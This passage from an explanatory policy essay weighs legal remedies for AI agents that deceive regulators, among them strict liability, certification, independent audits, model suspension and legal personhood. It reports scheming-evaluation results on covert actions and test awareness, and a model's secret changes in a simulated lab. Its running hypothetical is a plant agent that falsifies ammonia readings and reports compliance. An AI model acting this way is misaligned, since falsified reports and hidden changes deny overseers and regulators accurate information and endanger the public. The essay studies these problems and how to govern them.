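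Training can reduce deception when it teaches models the rule against it. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting, as Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* explains. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 8.7% to 0.3% in OpenAI's o4-mini, according to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*. In OpenAI's o3, it fell from 13% to 0.4%.

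AINews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that deception fell less in a set of more realistic conversations, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two sets of figures come from different methods, so they aren't directly comparable. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, the models also often recognised that they were being tested, which alone can make them behave better. This may explain some of the drop.

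### How this differs from people hiding evidence

People under threat also hide evidence, stay silent or avoid asking questions. The Volkswagen employees who deleted documents knew what they were hiding and from whom, but the model in Google's training run may not have intended to hide anything. Training may have removed the words that lost points and kept the shortcuts that earned points.

There is a good argument for treating a model's written reasoning as NASA treats pilots' reports, as information that stays useful only if nobody punishes its disclosure. In both cases, punishment makes disclosure rarer. A developer who reads about a shortcut in the model's reasoning can still correct the task that rewarded it.

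Developers also have ways of investigating a model that prosecutors can't use on a person. They can inspect its internal workings, copy it and run the same situation again with one detail changed. Apollo Research used such reruns to show that pressure caused most of GPT-4's illegal trades. Nobody could rerun the events of November 2016 to find out whether Boeing's engineer told Forkner about MCAS. Once a developer finds a fault, it can retrain the model and replace every copy, whereas imprisoning one engineer changes how others behave only if they learn from it.

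Repeated tests are less informative if the model recognises them. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the simulated laboratory. It made secret changes in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

Most of these methods are also available only to whoever controls the model. The chemical company may have only a log of its agent's actions, and the environmental agency may have only the false report.

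## What could take the place of a guilty individual?

The environmental agency could act more easily on the chemical plant's false report if the law no longer required proof that someone meant to deceive the agency. The table applies six possible measures to the plant's agent, which changed three high ammonia readings to 9 and reported full compliance.

| Measure | Who pays | What the agency must prove | What it encourages |
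|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the deployer | The chemical company | The report was false | Supervising the agent, or not using one |
| Liability of the developer | The company that built the model | The model was defective, or the developer was careless | Training models not to falsify records |
| Certification | The officer who signed the report | The officer skipped the required checks | Checking before filing |
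| Required logs and outside audit | The chemical company | A log is missing or altered | Preserving evidence |
| Suspension of the model | The company loses the agent, and the developer loses sales | Good grounds to think the model unsafe | Quick repairs |
| Legal personhood | The agent, from its own assets | The agent filed a false report | Depends on whether the agent values its assets |

### Strict liability for the company that uses the agent

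Under strict liability, the chemical company pays whenever its agent files a false report, however carefully it supervised the agent. Civil penalties under the Clean Water Act already work this way, but the $205,000 maximum was too small to make a $30,000 outside laboratory worthwhile when the agency discovered only one bad month in ten. A penalty above $300,000 would be enough if the laboratory stopped the problem altogether.

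A larger penalty could also discourage the company from checking. Arlen identified the same problem in companies that monitor their employees. Suppose the penalty is $400,000, and the laboratory discovers each false report only after the agent has filed it. A company that doesn't check expects to pay $40,000 a year. One that checks and confesses pays $30,000 for the laboratory and then the full $400,000. The company will check only if the penalty for a false report it finds and corrects itself is below $10,000.

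Arlen and Kraakman's objection to large discounts applies here too, because a company could accept this discount and keep giving its agent instructions that overemphasize meeting the limit. The agency could respond by refusing a second discount if the same agent falsifies records again.

Strict liability makes a company answer for its software as well as its employees, which removes any advantage it might gain by replacing employees with software. This liability works badly against a company too poor to pay, and even a rich company can't retrain a model it rents from someone else.

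### Liability for the developer

A developer can correct a fault once for all its customers. If 1,000 plants used the same model, outside laboratories would cost them a total of $30 million a year, while retraining the model might cost far less. But the developer has little reason to pay for retraining unless it bears some of the cost of false reports.

Proving that the model was at fault is difficult. The developer trained it, but the chemical company wrote its instructions, and Okamoto and colleagues' experiment with purchasing agents suggests that training and instructions both matter. A developer could therefore blame the company's instructions, sometimes correctly.

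From 9 December 2026, European Union rules treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. The rules cover harm to people and their private property, so they wouldn't help an agency that received a false report.

By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Three days of excess ammonia would probably be too minor to count as a critical harm. But the bill would again require proof of a guilty state of mind in the most serious cases, and a developer that trained its model carelessly could still be protected because it had published the required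 documents.

The agency's case would be simplest if it could fine the chemical company and leave the company to recover the money from the developer. The company couldn't recover the money if the developer's standard contract ruled out such claims, so legislators would have to limit those terms. Recovery would also fail if the company had downloaded a free model from a developer with no money or no presence in the country.

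### What happened when lawyers signed AI-written briefs

The plant's manager already certifies that each report is true to the best of their knowledge. A stronger certificate would name specific checks, such as comparing every figure with the sensor's original reading. Prosecutors could then charge a manager who signed without making the comparison, and they wouldn't have to show that the manager knew about the ammonia.

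Courts provide the closest real test of this idea. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal civil case certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A judge can usually punish the lawyer for failing to check a false citation, even without proof that the lawyer knew it was false.

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalls naively expecting the publicity to deter other lawyers, but such incidents multiplied. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions involving them worldwide by the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year.

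Those figures come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two thirds of the cases listed in October were American, according to figures from the software vendor Vaquill, partly because American court records are easier to search.

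The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, the database listed 117 for the fourth quarter. That figure will probably rise, because cases are often recorded late. The database now lists about 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than at the end of 2025. Even the third quarter had far more cases than the 2025 average of fewer than 240 a quarter.

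Recent penalties have mostly been modest. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge imposed sanctions of $3,000 on two lawyers. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. So (2026) reports in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* that the European Court of Human Rights went further and banned a Romanian lawyer. Some lawyers escape punishment. Charlotin records no sanction in a May 2026 Pennsylvania decision that involved one invented case and two misrepresented ones.

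A $3,000 fine gives a lawyer little reason to check a brief for invented cases. If checking takes two hours, worth $600, and removes a 5% chance of an invented case, it saves only $150 in expected fines, even if the judge would always notice. The fine would have to exceed $12,000 to justify the time. Embarrassment and lost clients may matter more, since judges name the lawyers in public rulings.

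### Did the sanctions reduce the errors?

The timing is weak evidence that sanctions worked. Cases rose for more than two years after the first well-known fine, and Charlotin attributes the later fall largely to better AI models and tools. Lawyers probably also used AI more in 2026, so the share of AI-assisted briefs with invented cases may have fallen faster than the totals did, but better models could explain that too.

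Science could be a useful comparison for court filings, because researchers who cite invented papers rarely face fines. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. If invented references fell as quickly in science as in court filings during 2026, better models would be the more likely cause, but a fall only in court filings would suggest that sanctions contributed more. Yin's estimate stops at 2025, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

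Some lawyers didn't check properly even after a court had caught them. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who cited invented cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

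The cases he cited were real, which made the errors harder to spot. If lawyers check only that a case exists, certification will remove the most obvious errors and leave the subtler ones. One American state addressed this in 2026 by changing its court rules to make filers verify that their authorities both exist and "are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

Certification should work better in court than at the chemical plant, because opposing lawyers want to find mistakes and anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute. The agency has no opposing party to check the company's report, and if the agent has overwritten the sensor readings, even an honest manager can't verify it. A signature therefore gives little assurance unless the company keeps records that the agent can't alter.

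### The nearest human

Certification can also lead to the wrong person being punished. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the company that built it.

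One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of relying on automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

A plant manager could end up in the same position. Suppose the agent delivers a 60-page report an hour before the deadline and the company expects the manager to sign it. The manager can't check the figures in time, so signing mainly determines who takes the blame. The company might prefer this arrangement because it could offer prosecutors the manager who signed.

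The usual reply is that authority must match responsibility. Anyone who certifies the report should be able to see the original readings, delay the filing and switch off the agent. The Park rule on responsible officers already requires prosecutors to show that the executive had the power to prevent the violation.

The Delaware judge also took control into account. A third lawyer, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute. He accepted responsibility for its errors, and the judge found that he had broken professional rules but did not fine him. That was fair to someone who hadn't written the brief, but as a general rule it would encourage companies to give managers reports at the last minute and managers not to complain. Managers who have no time to check a report should be required to refuse to sign it, and should be protected from dismissal for refusing.

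### An experiment with a safety lead

An experiment on teams of AI agents gives some support to combining responsibility with authority. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

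Some teams of nine agents made choices that were much less safe than those of a single agent using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two other models, the difference was one to five points. Agents in teams tended to check only their own part of the software, and when they noticed a danger elsewhere, they often ignored it or left it to others.

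The researchers then had the team's manager put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. Across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points. When the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements, the gain was 32 points. Neither telling every agent that it was personally responsible nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap.

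This resembles the reasoning behind Britain's Senior Managers regime, which gives each part of a bank's business a named manager. But the safety lead faced no punishment, so the experiment is evidence for assigning the job clearly, not for threatening whoever holds it. On its own, the appointment worked with some models but did little with others. In a second task, a news recommender, both measures together only partly closed the gap for one model. All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents were making a difficult choice, not lying to anyone.

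The company could assign a second agent at the plant to check the report against the sensor readings and give it the power to block the filing. That might prevent the false report, but the company would still need a person to answer to the agency if both agents failed.

### Prison terms in current bills

Some American legislators want AI executives to face much harsher penalties than a fine for a careless signature. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to evade these prohibitions, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

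The bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), so prosecutors wouldn't always have to prove intent. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, but they would still have to prove it against a particular person.

The bill mainly punishes building or using prohibited systems, so it wouldn't directly address the ammonia report. It might apply to an executive who lied to the new agency to get a system approved, if a court treated that as getting around the ban. Reason notes that the bill would also outlaw any system with at least one of six listed traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The model behind the plant's agent might have that capacity, and using it would then be illegal even if the agent reported the ammonia honestly.

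*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Sanders's bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress when he unveiled it. A Tennessee bill that National Law Review criticises would make it a serious felony to "knowingly train" an AI system to simulate a human being. The Tennessee bill doesn't help with unintended deception, because a prosecutor would again have to prove what somebody knew.

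### Logs and auditors

If the plant's sensors sent a copy of every reading to storage that the agent could read but not change, the agency could compare the copy with the monthly report. Suppose this raised the chance of detecting a bad month from one in ten to one in two. The existing $205,000 penalty would then cost the company over $100,000 a year on average, enough to justify a $30,000 laboratory without any change in the law on guilt. The agency could also fine the company for a missing log, which is much easier to prove than a lie.

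Logs are useful only if someone examines them, and an outside auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company chooses and pays for the audit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

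The Gujarat experiment, published in 2013, is particularly good evidence because it involved false reports to a regulator and because researchers independently measured the pollution. It suggests that who appoints the auditor matters a great deal.

The White House's current plan leaves that choice to the companies. Under an accord with the Trump administration, leading AI companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

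In October the administration's task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has little power to act on that warning because it relies on a voluntary agreement. If the companies pick auditors who want to be hired again, the audits could repeat the problem researchers found in Gujarat.

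In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies, and that the government have the power to block risky training. None of these measures depends on finding a guilty employee. They would also give outsiders evidence that a developer might otherwise keep to itself, though the evaluators would need to be independent of the companies they work in. The proposals may have a better chance from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be unenthusiastic about new rules.

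These plans concern the developers of powerful models, not the chemical company. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a separate bill, covers organisations that use AI agents, but its guidelines would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams. The environmental agency could do more by making tamper-proof sensor records a condition of the plant's permit.

### Suspending the model

An agency can often withhold permission faster than prosecutors can win a case, as Volkswagen and Cruise found. If the environmental agency could bar the agent from preparing reports until the developer fixed it, the developer and the company using the agent would both have an immediate reason to find the fault. The agency would need good evidence that the agent was unsafe, but it wouldn't have to prove anyone guilty.

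Suspending the agent entirely could do harm because it also runs the plant's wastewater treatment. If nobody on the staff can still run the treatment by hand, switching the agent off might release more ammonia than the false report concealed. The agency could instead stop the agent from editing records but let it keep operating the pumps. The agency could also require the company to keep enough trained staff to take over.

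Withdrawing the underlying model everywhere would be harder still. Hospitals and other plants might depend on it, and an agency might hesitate to disrupt thousands of blameless users over one company's false report. If the agency withdrew models readily, companies would have a strong reason to hide faults. The agency would also have to make the developer show that it had removed the fault, to keep out near-copies of the withdrawn model.

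Suspension needs a penalty for companies that ignore the order, such as the daily fine in the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025. The bill would fine anyone who deployed an advanced AI system without complying with its testing programme at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That would quickly become expensive for the chemical company, but a large developer might accept several days of fines to keep a profitable model on sale.

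### An agent with its own money

Making the agent a legal person would let the agency fine the agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, law and related fields opposed the idea in an open letter the following year.

The idea has academic defenders. In 1992, the law professor Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI system could manage a trust, and suggested that insurance could cover the losses it caused. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They reason that a system with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with people.

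Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported. This could happen in the chemical plant example. Suppose the company gave its AI agent $50,000 and the agent owed a $205,000 penalty. If the regulator could not also pursue the company, it could not collect the remaining $155,000. The company would then have a reason to give its riskiest work to the agent with the least money, much as some companies use poorly funded subsidiaries to limit their losses.

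Compulsory insurance would fix the shortage of money, and the insurer might inspect the agent before covering it. But a legislature could require the company to buy the same insurance without making the agent a legal person. Personhood would improve deterrence only if the agent cared about losing its assets. The threat of a fine on their employer influenced some of the purchasing agents in Okamoto and colleagues' study, so an agent might also protect its own account. An agent that remembers nothing between tasks and has no use for money would have much less reason to do so. Salib and Goldstein's argument is mainly about systems that pursue lasting goals of their own, and nothing suggests that the plant's agent has any.

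Legal personhood for an AI system would be most useful if the system ran a company with no human managers or owners the agency could reach, because the agency would otherwise have nobody to sue. Even then, the state could refuse to register such a company until a person or an insurer agreed to pay its penalties.
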